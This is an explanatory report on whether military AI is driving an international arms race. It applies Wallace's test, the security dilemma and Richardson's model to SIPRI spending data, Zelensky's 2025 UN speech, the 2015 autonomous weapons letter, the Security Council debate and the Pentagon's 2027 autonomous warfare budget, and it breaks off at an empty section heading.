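# Military AI and the arms race: whether artificial intelligence is driving an international arms race, and whether it can be restrained

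## What an arms race is and how to recognise one

An arms race is a contest in which two or more rival states build up arms abnormally fast, each in response to the others. The term dates from the nineteenth century, and the standard examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Over the past decade, officials and researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) traces part of that history. In a 2015 open letter, prominent AI and robotics researchers warned that a global race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a US under secretary of defense, said that such a race might exist but that the United States had not yet joined it. In 2020 Will Roper,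 then the US Air Force's chief acquisition officer, warned against falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

Whether they were right depends partly on the facts and partly on how an arms race is defined. The question also matters in practice. Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that talk of a race can itself do harm, because a military that believes it is behind has a reason to cut testing short and field unsafe systems.

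### Wallace's test

The political scientist Michael Wallace offered a usable test in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). He wanted to know whether arms races make disputes between major powers more likely to end in war, so he had to distinguish such races from routine military modernisation. As Scharre describes the criteria, military spending must grow at abnormal rates in two or more states at the same time. The historical norm is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while in an arms race the figure exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. A budget doubles in about sixteen years at 4.5 percent, a little over seven at 10 percent, and under four at 20 percent.

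A military build-up is an arms race only if the pressure for it comes from military competition between the states, not from forces at home such as an arms industry seeking orders. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and the foreign and defence policy of each must depend heavily on the other's. A country that replaces its old tanks is therefore not in an arms race, even if it has a particular enemy in mind. Nor is a great power that arms against a much weaker neighbour.

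To measure growth, Wallace smoothed each state's spending over time and multiplied the two growth rates, so that the product would be high only when both sides' spending was growing quickly. Critics objected that the index could still mistake one country's build-up for a race. For example, if one state's spending grows at 20 percent and its rival's at a normal 4 percent, the pair scores 80, the same as two states growing at 8 and 10 percent. It is safer to look at each side separately.

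The thresholds are a convention. Other scholars use different figures or none, though they commonly require growth well above normal. Because the test measures total military spending, it can miss a shift to a new technology. A government that cancels ships and spends the money on autonomous drones may change its forces a great deal while its total budget barely changes. Scharre found that military AI spending was far too small to count as an arms race, but that finding applies only to the budgets of the time.

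### The security dilemma

Wallace's criteria help an observer recognise a race, but they do not explain why two states that would both prefer to spend less might end up in one. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. A navy large enough to protect one state's shipping is also large enough to raid another's coast and cut off its trade, whatever the first state's government intends. No authority above the states can guarantee that the navy won't be used this way. So the second state builds ships too, and the first takes them as proof that it was right to worry.

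Jervis illustrates this reasoning with a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain or only Russia built one, that country would gain an advantage. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be gone. The memorandum recommended building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

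The dilemma is mildest where defence is easier than attack and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without frightening its neighbours. It also eases when a state could survive being cheated by a rival. Jervis argues that such a state can wait to see what the rival does and need not arm in advance. Software probably makes the dilemma worse, because it blurs the line between defensive and offensive weapons. A program that recognises vehicles in a video feed is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

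Arming can still be the right policy. The political scientist Charles Glaser, whose work Scharre takes up, points out that making a rival less secure can be useful, for instance by deterring an attack. The drawback is that the rival may respond, but sometimes arming is the best policy available even when a response is certain. Glaser's conditions for this include a military balance that favours attack, a declining state that faces a rising one, and a new technology that makes the leading power's existing weapons obsolete. In other situations, restraint or an arms control agreement would serve the state better. Evidence that a race is under way therefore does not show whether either side would be wise to leave it.

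### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, put this spiral of action and reaction into two equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares their place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics. Let x be the arms of country A and y the arms of country B, in yearly military spending for example. Then:

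dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side, dx/dt, is the rate at which A's arms grow. The term ky is A's reaction to B, and a larger k means that A adds more for each unit of arms B has. The term −ax is fatigue, the strain that A's own arms put on its economy, which slows further growth in arms. The constant g is grievance, the hostility or ambition that would lead A to arm even if B had no weapons. The second equation has the same terms for B. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes k and l as mutual fear, and a and b as "internal brakes".

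In this model, two hostile states can arm against each other and still reach a plateau. If the two countries are alike (a = b, k = l, g = h) and start with equal arms, both equations reduce to dx/dt = (k − a)x + g, and arms stop changing when x = g/(a − k). With a = 0.5, k = 0.3, g = 10 and time in years, arms settle at 10/0.2 = 50. At that level, fear of the rival adds 15 a year, grievance adds 10 and fatigue takes away 25. At 40, the sum is 12 + 10 − 20, so arms rise by 2 a year; at 60, it is 18 + 10 − 30, so they fall by 2.

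If k rises to 0.6, fear outweighs fatigue and the plateau disappears. Starting from 50, arms grow at first by 15 a year, then faster as they accumulate. They reach about 308 after ten years and about 1,008 after twenty, and keep growing without limit. Goodwill does not always prevent this. If g is −10, meaning that each state is well disposed to the other, arms that start below 100 shrink to nothing, but arms that start above 100 still grow without limit.

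When the countries differ, the plateau is stable only if ab is greater than kl, so a calm country can offset a nervous one, within limits. Smith notes that three countries together may be unstable even if each pair is stable.

Governments also react late. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) adds a delay to the equations for the time that intelligence, parliamentary debate and factory construction take. It proves that even when ab exceeds kl, the balance holds only if the delay stays below a critical length. With a longer delay, each state responds to an out-of-date level of its rival's arms, and both sides' arms rise and fall instead of settling. For the example above, with a = 0.5 and k = 0.3, the paper's formula gives a limit of just under two years, which is short for weapons procurement.

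The model includes no budget limit, no decision to go to war and no strategy. Richardson said it showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". It also does not specify what x and y measure, which could be spending, the number of warheads or the accuracy of missiles. Smith sees this vagueness as a strength, because the model applies to so many rivalries, and as a weakness, because it is hard to say what evidence would refute it.

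It is also hard to show that a rivalry caused a build-up. Richardson took the steep rise in spending by the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914 as support for his equations. But Smith points out that the same rise could come from a military-industrial complex inside each country, or from two countries both arming against a third. Statistical work has only partly separated these explanations. Using global data for 1960–99, Collier and Hoeffler estimated in *Military expenditure* that an initial rise in one country's military spending eventually leads to a rise more than twice as large in both that country and its neighbour. The evidence for stable reactions between particular pairs of states is weaker. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both went nuclear.

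### What counts as military AI

It is harder to decide what to count with military AI than with battleships, because people use the term for at least three different things. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. Militaries already automate some defences of ships, bases and vehicles against rockets and missiles, because a human would respond too late. A decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or plans, which a person then approves or rejects. Although it doesn't fire weapons, it can change how many targets a force attacks in a day. Militaries also use AI in logistics, intelligence and cyber operations, for example to predict when an engine will need a new part, translate intercepted calls or look for weak points in an enemy's network.

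A budget may list both autonomous drones and software that orders spare parts as AI. A surge in drone purchases is an arms build-up in the ordinary sense, but it is not obvious that a surge in spending on the software is one too.

Military AI spending is hard to measure because AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the economy and not only in weapons. Scharre compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank. Private companies make most of the investment, and most of that does not go into weapons. The same data centre can train a customer-service program and a targeting program, and an outside analyst has no good way to divide the cost between them. Drones raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If the guidance chip and its software cost a fraction of the price of the aircraft, it is unclear whether the whole drone should count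 as AI spending or only the chip. Software also costs almost nothing to copy, so spending is a poor guide to how widely an army uses it.

A count of weapons can also leave out the source of a country's military advantage. According to figures Scharre cites, China produced roughly a third of the world's manufactures in 1790 and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe's share was 62 percent and China's was 6 percent, and Europe's military power had grown with its industry. If AI has similar effects, civilian adoption may matter more to the balance of power than anything in a defence budget. Competition over that adoption would be a technology race rather than an arms race, even though its military consequences would be large.

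Some writers use the term more loosely. Biologists speak of an arms race when foxes evolve to catch rabbits and rabbits evolve to escape. Scharre rejects the strict label for AI but finds the biological sense useful for describing a possible competition in speed, in which militaries hand more decisions to machines to keep up with each other and none gains a lasting lead. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe arms race dynamics in military AI as "already observable", and point to smaller wars as testing grounds from which AI capabilities spread. Both claims may be correct, but they concern how fast weapons and tactics change, and a state can adapt quickly without arming abnormally fast.

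### Whether arms races lead to war

Wallace found that serious disputes between major powers nearly always ended in war if an arms race had come first, and hardly ever did otherwise. Diehl (1983), in a reply also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised Wallace's coding and index, and could not reproduce the result. Much of Wallace's result rested on the two world wars, which he had counted as many separate wars between pairs of states. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the disagreement by testing the competing measures of arms races against the competing lists of disputes.

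| Study | Wars among disputes that followed an arms race | Wars among other disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

The difference in Diehl's figures could be due to chance, but the difference in Sample's is too large for that. Arms races and war are therefore probably linked, though much more weakly than Wallace thought. Whether arms races cause wars remains in dispute, because states also arm when they expect a war. Many wars also happen without an arms race. Richardson noted that historians mention an arms race in only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

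In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) study military spending in general, using data on 161 countries over 75 years. They find no increase in the risk of conflict in the first few years after spending rises. Ten years after a 12 percent rise, which is the average yearly change in their data, conflict was 2 percent less likely than usual. The risk fell by 3.6 percent in democracies but rose by 0.84 percent in autocracies. When wars did happen, the same 12 percent rise went with 1.8 percent more battle deaths a year, although the spending country's own losses fell by 3.4 percent. Most of the conflicts in the data are civil wars, so the results are weak evidence about a race between great powers, but they are a reason to consider the deadliness of war separately from its likelihood.

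### Four questions

A claim that AI is driving a destructive arms race combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Is military effort growing abnormally fast? Wallace's mark of 10 percent a year after inflation is the yardstick, and both sides have to reach it.
2. Is a rival the cause? Domestic politics, the arms industry or a third country can produce the same rise in spending.
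3. How much of the growth is AI? The answer depends on whether the figures cover autonomous weapons, decision-support systems, or every program that a defence ministry buys.
4. Does AI make war more destructive? Budgets are of little help here. The evidence has to come from the fighting itself: how many targets forces attack, how often they hit the wrong ones, and how many people die.

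## The claim at the United Nations: Zelensky's speech of September 2025

On 24 September 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine told the United Nations (UN) General Assembly that the world was living through "the most destructive arms race in human history" because this one included AI. Ukraine was then in the fourth year of Russia's full-scale invasion. The speech was mainly an appeal for help against Russia, and the remark about AI was part of that appeal.

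Zelensky's argument in the official text, *Speech by the President During the General Debate* (President of Ukraine, 2025), begins with the weakness of international institutions. They had not stopped the wars in Ukraine, Gaza or Sudan, he said, so states could rely only on friends and weapons. Weapons were also changing fast. Drones had once been so expensive and complex that only the strongest countries could use them, but now even simple ones could fly thousands of kilometres. Nineteen Russian drones had recently entered Polish airspace, and the defenders had shot down only four. Companies were already working on drones that shoot down other drones. Zelensky predicted that drones would soon fight each other, attack infrastructure and target people with no human involved except "the few who control AI systems".

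Zelensky therefore called for global rules on AI in weapons, a task "just as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons". But his main remedy was to stop Russia. He argued that ending the war, and the global arms race with it, would cost less than building underground kindergartens, guarding every port against sea drones, or waiting to see who first put a nuclear warhead on a simple drone. He said only Russia was to blame. The presidency's summary, *The UN Must Pressure Russia to Stop the War and Prevent Catastrophe* (President of Ukraine, 2025), also opens with the demand to stop Russia.

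Zelensky said only that the arms race "includes" AI, but several reports of the speech presented AI as its cause. Leff (2025), in *Ukraine's Zelenskyy issues a stark warning about a global arms race*, wrote of an "artificial intelligence-driven war and arms race", and Vakulina (2025), in *Weapons decide who survives, Zelenskyy tells the UN General Assembly*, described the race in similar terms. On the United Nations page for the speech, the official summary reports the arms race claim without mentioning AI, while the news story below it is headed "AI-fuelled global arms race". Zelensky's own examples point to a smaller role for AI. He said that cheap drones had created "dead zones" dozens of kilometres deep where no vehicle could move, and that those drones were simple, mass-produced and "without AI – yet".

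### Separating the claims

The speech contains at least four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| An arms race is under way | Wallace's test: abnormal growth on both sides, caused by the rivalry |
| AI is part of it, or drives it | AI's share of what states buy, and whether they would have armed without it |
| It is the most destructive in history | The size of arsenals, the number of deaths and the spread of weapons, compared with earlier races |
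| The world needs rules for AI in weapons | Gaps in existing law, and whether states would obey new rules and could check that others did |

Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, rules on autonomous weapons might protect civilians even if there were no arms race.

Zelensky also had an interest in persuading people of all four claims. Ukraine depends on other countries' money, and a worldwide danger that begins with Russia gives every government a reason to help. Ukraine also builds the kind of weapons he described, and he used the speech to announce that it would open up arms exports. "You don't need to start this race from scratch," he told potential partners. A country that sells drones gains when its customers fear falling behind. Zelensky's interest does not make the claims false, and few leaders have seen as much of drone warfare, but it is a reason to check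 them against figures from elsewhere.

### World military spending

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the most widely used figures on military budgets. SIPRI (2026) reported that world military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, the highest total it had ever recorded and the eleventh annual rise in a row. After inflation, spending rose by 2.9 percent, compared with 9.7 percent in 2024. The slowdown came largely from the United States, which approved no new military aid for Ukraine that year. SIPRI counts such aid as spending by the donor. Outside the United States, spending grew by 9.2 percent.

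The growth is less unusual over a longer period. World spending rose by 41 percent between 2016 and 2025, or about 3.9 percent a year, slightly below the 4 to 5 percent that Wallace treated as normal. But arms races take place between particular rivals, so a world total can hide one. The table shows growth after inflation for some of the main rivalries, with yearly averages calculated from SIPRI's figures for the decade.

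| Rivals | Growth in 2025 | Average yearly growth, 2016–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia / Ukraine | 5.9% / 20% | 7.8% / 36% |
| Russia / Central and Western Europe | 5.9% / 16% | 7.8% / 6.8% |
| United States / China | −7.5% / 7.4% | 1.2% / 5.5% |
| China / Taiwan | 7.4% / 14% | 5.5% / 5.3% |
| India / Pakistan | 8.9% / 11% | 3.7% / 2.0% |
| Israel / Iran | −4.9% / −5.6% | 9.2% / −0.1% |

None of these pairs had both sides above Wallace's mark of 10 percent, either in 2025 or on average over the decade. India and Pakistan came closest in 2025, the year they fought a four-day conflict.

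The result for Russia and Ukraine depends on the period. Russia's military spending grew in 2025 at its slowest rate since the invasion of 2022, so average growth for the war years alone would be higher. Wartime spending is also a poor measure of an arms race because much of it goes on the fighting. Ukraine revised its 2025 budget twice, adding $17.7 billion for ammunition, arms production and personnel.

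The figures for Russia, China and Ukraine are estimates, and SIPRI believes that Iran's official figures are almost certainly too low. According to SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026), Congress approved more than $1 trillion in military spending for 2026, and the total could reach $1.5 trillion in 2027 if Congress accepts President Trump's proposal. Growth on that scale would take the United States far past Wallace's mark.

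SIPRI explains many of the large increases country by country, and AI is not among the causes it names. Spending in Europe, which contributed most to the world rise in 2025, grew because of the war in Ukraine, doubt about American protection, and pressure from Washington on its NATO allies to spend more. In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to raise their spending target from 2 to 5 percent of GDP by 2035. Japan increased spending in response to China and North Korea, and Taiwan did so in response to Chinese military exercises around the island. Algeria and Morocco armed against each other over Western Sahara, and Guyana armed against Venezuela over an oil-rich border region.

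Most of these governments were responding to a rival, as Wallace's test requires. Nigeria, whose spending rose by 55 percent, was instead fighting insurgents at home. In Europe and Taiwan, part of the pressure to spend more came from a friendly power.

These causes explain why governments want stronger forces, but not what they buy. AI could account for a growing share of purchases without being the reason for them. The spending totals reveal little about purchases, because they also cover salaries, pensions and operations, and weapons are usually a minority of the total. SIPRI does report that as the war in Ukraine became one of attrition, Russia turned to buying large numbers of cheaper weapons, especially drones, which partly made up for the aircraft and armoured vehicles it had lost.

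The same figures cast doubt on Zelensky's claim that ending the war would end the global arms race. Peace in Ukraine would remove a major cause of the rise in European military spending. It would do much less to slow spending in Asia and Oceania, which grew by 8.1 percent in 2025, the fastest growth since 2009, and where China's spending has risen for 31 years in a row. Xiao Liang, a researcher at SIPRI, expects world spending to keep growing through 2026 and beyond because of the number of current crises and many states' long-term spending targets.

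### Comparison with the nuclear arms race

Whether this arms race is "the most destructive" depends on what the phrase means. It could refer to the damage existing weapons can do, the number of people they are killing now, or how cheaply and widely they are spreading.

The claim is wrong by a wide margin if it refers to the damage weapons could do. Nine states held about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. One warhead exploded over a large city could kill more people in a day than the war in Ukraine killed in all of 2025. The world total has fallen since the end of the Cold War, as Russia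 and the United States have dismantled retired warheads.

That decline may be about to end. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that usable stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025. China now has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, but even 1,000 by 2030 would be only about a quarter of the Russian or the American stockpile. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Kristensen says that states turning to nuclear solutions are "fuelling arms-race dynamics". The arms race that could do the most damage today is therefore probably the nuclear one, and it would exist without AI.

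Armed conflicts killed about 238,000 people in 2025, none of them with nuclear weapons, according to the SIPRI yearbook (2026). Ukraine accounted for 78,350 of those deaths, 6 percent more than the year before. The world total was 4.2 percent lower than in 2024 but higher than in any other year since 2018, when the comparable data begin. These figures don't separate deaths by weapon, so they cannot show how many people drones killed, let alone drones that used AI. Nor do they show that destruction has reached a historical record, since the build-ups before the two world wars preceded conflicts that killed tens of millions.

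Zelensky's case is strongest on the spread of weapons. Eighty years after the first nuclear bombs, only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because highly enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to produce. Attack drones need neither. On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web, Ukraine used more than 100 drones that it had smuggled into Russia over several months. SIPRI reports that they damaged 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers.

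The attack suggests that cheap drones could also add to nuclear danger, because a state that fears losing its nuclear forces to a surprise attack has a reason to keep them on higher alert. SIPRI uses the term "arms race" for drones too, but it means a competition between drones and the defences against them. That is closer to the biologists' sense of the term than to Wallace's.

### The 2015 open letter

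AI researchers had warned of cheap, widespread weapons ten years earlier. In July 2015 two of them, Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, presented the open letter on autonomous weapons at a conference in Buenos Aires. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people among the early signatories. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak both signed.

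The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) described an AI arms race that had not yet begun and presented a choice between starting it and preventing it. The letter predicted that if the race began, autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no costly or scarce raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. They would eventually reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

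They also addressed the argument that replacing soldiers with machines could reduce casualties for the army that owned the machines, replying that it could also make going to war easier. Some critics gave more weight to the reduction in casualties and argued that robots on the battlefield could save lives (Associated Press, 2015).

The letter covered only autonomous weapons and expressly excluded cruise missiles and drones for which a human pilot makes every targeting decision. Many of the drones in Zelensky's speech would therefore not have counted. The speech does not mention the letter, and the phrase "AI arms race" was common by 2025. The researchers used the phrase for a future danger from one class of weapon, while Zelensky applied it to a war already under way and to drones in general. The prediction about cheapness has come true sooner than the one about autonomy. Drones became cheap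 and plentiful within ten years, but Zelensky still described those that created the dead zones as working without AI.

### The Security Council debate

Lederer (2025) pointed out in *Ukraine's Zelensky says world is in 'most destructive arms race in history'* that Zelensky's call for rules echoed António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. Guterres opened a UN Security Council debate on AI the same afternoon. According to an automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (United Nations, 2025), he said that recent conflicts had become testing grounds for AI-powered targeting. He repeated a call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, with a legally binding instrument by 2026, and said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He did not mention an arms race. He argued that people must keep authority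 over life and death and that weapons must comply with international law, which would hold even if no state were arming abnormally fast.

Other speakers did use the phrase. Lee Jae-myung, the president of South Korea, said that an "AI-driven arms race" might make the world less stable if AI escaped human control. Ahmed Attaf, Algeria's foreign minister, treated the race as a fact and wanted rules to curb it. Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the prime minister of Greece, warned that "malign actors are racing ahead" and concluded that responsible states must invest in defensive AI too, but said that this was "not a call for a new arms race". His argument illustrates the security dilemma, since a rival could use the same words to justify its own AI programme.

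Khawaja Muhammad Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, was more concerned with how wars start. The United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General* reports that Asif said that year's conflict between India and Pakistan was the first time one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. Asif argued that AI makes force politically easier to use and leaves less time for diplomacy. These effects could make a crisis more dangerous even if neither side was increasing its spending.

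The major powers disagreed about international rules. The American representative said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, objecting to global governance in general rather than to limits on particular weapons. The representative argued that broad overregulation would concentrate power and make the use of AI "for tyranny and conquest" more likely. Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice-minister for foreign affairs, urged countries to reach a consensus on global governance. The Russian representative spoke about AI's effects on growth and jobs, and warned that a widening digital divide could lead to new conflicts.

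Even states that want rules would need a way to check that others were following them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who briefed the Council, said that because countries may not trust each other, agreements on AI would need new verification technology, as nuclear agreements had. Zelensky compared the urgency of AI rules to that of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but the nuclear regime is itself under strain. In May 2026 the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

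## The United States: the $54.6 billion request for autonomous warfare

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office set up in late 2025 to acquire and integrate unmanned systems. DAWG had received $225.9 million for 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the increase appeared to be the largest in a single year for any American defence programme or office. At face value, the request is better evidence of an AI arms race than world spending totals, which do not show what governments buy. But nearly all the money depended on a bill that Congress had not passed, and part of the increase came from moving existing programmes under a new heading.

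### From the Third Offset to Replicator

American plans for military autonomy are older than the full-scale war in Ukraine. In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then defense secretary, announced a search for technologies that would keep the United States ahead of China and Russia, both of which were modernising quickly. Officials called this the Third Offset because it followed two earlier efforts to offset the Soviet Union's larger army, first with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then with guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors from the 1970s. The Third Offset centred on AI and autonomy, mainly to help soldiers and commanders. Project Maven, which began using AI to analyse drone video in 2017, grew out of the same effort.

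Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who led the Third Offset, worried that competition might push militaries further than they wanted to go. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre quotes him asking how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made bad decisions faster.

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced the Replicator initiative, which was meant to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The drones would be "attritable", the Pentagon's word for cheap enough to lose. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported that the Pentagon requested $500 million for Replicator in 2025. That was less than a tenth of one percent of the Pentagon's budget.

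By 2025 Replicator was "limping along", according to Defense One (2026). Members of Congress criticised its slow progress. Although rivalry with China had prompted the Pentagon to launch the programme, Replicator had neither a permanent home there nor steady funding. The Pentagon dissolved it late that year and moved its work to DAWG.

### What the 2027 request contains

The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027, the year that began on 1 October 2026, was $1.5 trillion. Of this, $1.15 trillion would go through the regular yearly spending bills. The other $350 billion would go through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. Reconciliation money is "mandatory" spending, which the law grants directly, often for several years, without renewal in the yearly bills.

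Only $1 billion of DAWG's money was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion was in the reconciliation request, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. Some reports therefore give DAWG's total as $53.6 billion and others as $54.6 billion. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* gives a similar figure, $54.0 billion, for autonomous and remotely operated systems across the department. The similarity appears to be a coincidence, because that total leaves out some of DAWG's money and includes about $15 billion from elsewhere.

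The widest total comes from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.)

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $53.6 billion | The reconciliation money for DAWG, under the name "drone dominance" |
| $54.6 billion | The same, plus $1 billion for DAWG in the regular budget |
| $54.0 billion | All autonomous and remotely operated systems, including $39.2 billion of the drone dominance money |
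| $74.2 billion | Drone dominance, plus $20.6 billion for other autonomous systems and counter-drone weapons |

Bloomberg's $75 billion is probably the last of these figures with DAWG's extra $1 billion added.

The drone dominance money covers five areas: supplying forces under attack, software that lets unmanned systems work together, preparing units to use these systems, defence against enemy drones, and bulk purchases that would encourage manufacturers to expand. The separate $20.6 billion includes attack drones that destroy themselves on impact, an unmanned jet that flies alongside piloted fighters, and the MQ-25, a drone that refuels other aircraft.

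DAWG's budget would be 242 times its 2026 level, but American spending on drones would grow far less. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" unmanned efforts across the department for the first time, including purchases, operations, training and maintenance. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said that the armed services would run many of the programmes themselves. It is fairer to compare the 2027 request of $74.2 billion with everything the Pentagon sought for such systems in 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* reports that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons that year, or $16.5 billion in all. The 2027 request is about four and a half times as much.

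Even that probably overstates the growth in yearly spending, because DAWG would have up to five years to spend the reconciliation money. If it spent equal amounts each year, total drone and counter-drone spending would be about $31 billion in 2027, a little less than double the 2026 request. If it spent the money in two years, an option the official described, the total would be about $47 billion, nearly three times the 2026 request. The plan is to spend more in the early years. Yearly spending therefore seems likely to double or triple, which is still very fast for a programme of this size. These figures are rough, because the 2026 request may also have included money for later years.

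### What Congress did

Hurst said the Pentagon put so much of DAWG's budget into reconciliation because it would have more freedom over when to commit the money, the increase was a one-time boost, and the technology was changing quickly. The choice was risky. Breaking Defense pointed out in April that Democrats might win a chamber of Congress in November, and that the prospects for another reconciliation bill were poor.

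In July, House Republicans proposed a reconciliation plan with only $60 billion for defence. The House adopted the budget resolution for it by two votes, but the Senate had not voted on one by the November elections, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026). Democrats won control of the Congress that meets in January 2027, which left Republicans a few weeks to act. On 12 November Trump urged them to pass the full $350 billion at once. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called that sum the minimum needed, but *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reported that observers thought the full request was unlikely to pass. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" and that any smaller one would have to cover the shortfall that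 Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget, according to *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The regular spending bills were late too. House appropriators released a $1 trillion bill in June (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*), but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft in mid-November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year. It moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget, but little of that was for DAWG. The committee's summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. If that is on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG would have about $4 billion, nearly eighteen times its 2026 budget but only 7 percent of what the Pentagon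 asked for.

The Senate Appropriations Committee objected more to the method of funding than to the drones. It argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that "one-time infusions of cash" would not persuade companies to invest in factories, because they need to know that orders will continue. It added that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it.

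On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar command in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). An internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin limited operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind, but the officials behind the memo wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if legislation did not come. The Pentagon can therefore reorganise around autonomous weapons before it has the money to buy them in the planned numbers.

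### Whether spending is growing abnormally fast

Whether the United States passes Wallace's threshold of 10 percent growth after inflation depends largely on what Congress does with reconciliation. Greenberg Traurig puts the full request at $445 billion above the 2026 level, which implies total defence funding of about $1,055 billion in 2026.

| Outcome for 2027 | Total | Growth over 2026, before inflation |
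|---|---|---|
| Congress approves the full request | $1,500 billion | 42% |
| Congress approves the regular request and the House's $60 billion | $1,210 billion | 15% |
| Congress approves only the regular request | $1,150 billion | 9% |

The first outcome would far exceed Wallace's mark, the second would probably exceed it, and the third would fall short. However, reconciliation money also inflated the 2026 total. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025) shows that $113.3 billion of that year's $961.6 billion request was mandatory. Without such one-time money, the increase in the regular budget looks much steeper, at 22.6 percent according to Pentagon officials.

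These figures are also for money that Congress makes available, while SIPRI and Wallace tried to measure what governments spend. If the Pentagon takes years to use a large grant, spending will rise later and more gradually than the totals above suggest.

One year of spending would not be enough to tell whether this is an arms race, because Wallace's measure smooths out brief surges. Hurst called the 2027 request a "generational investment", while Breaking Defense suggested that it might be a one-year surge. If Congress approves most of it and then keeps spending at that level, the United States will have made one very large increase, but a race would require further increases, matched by abnormal growth in the other side's spending.

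### China, Ukraine and American industry

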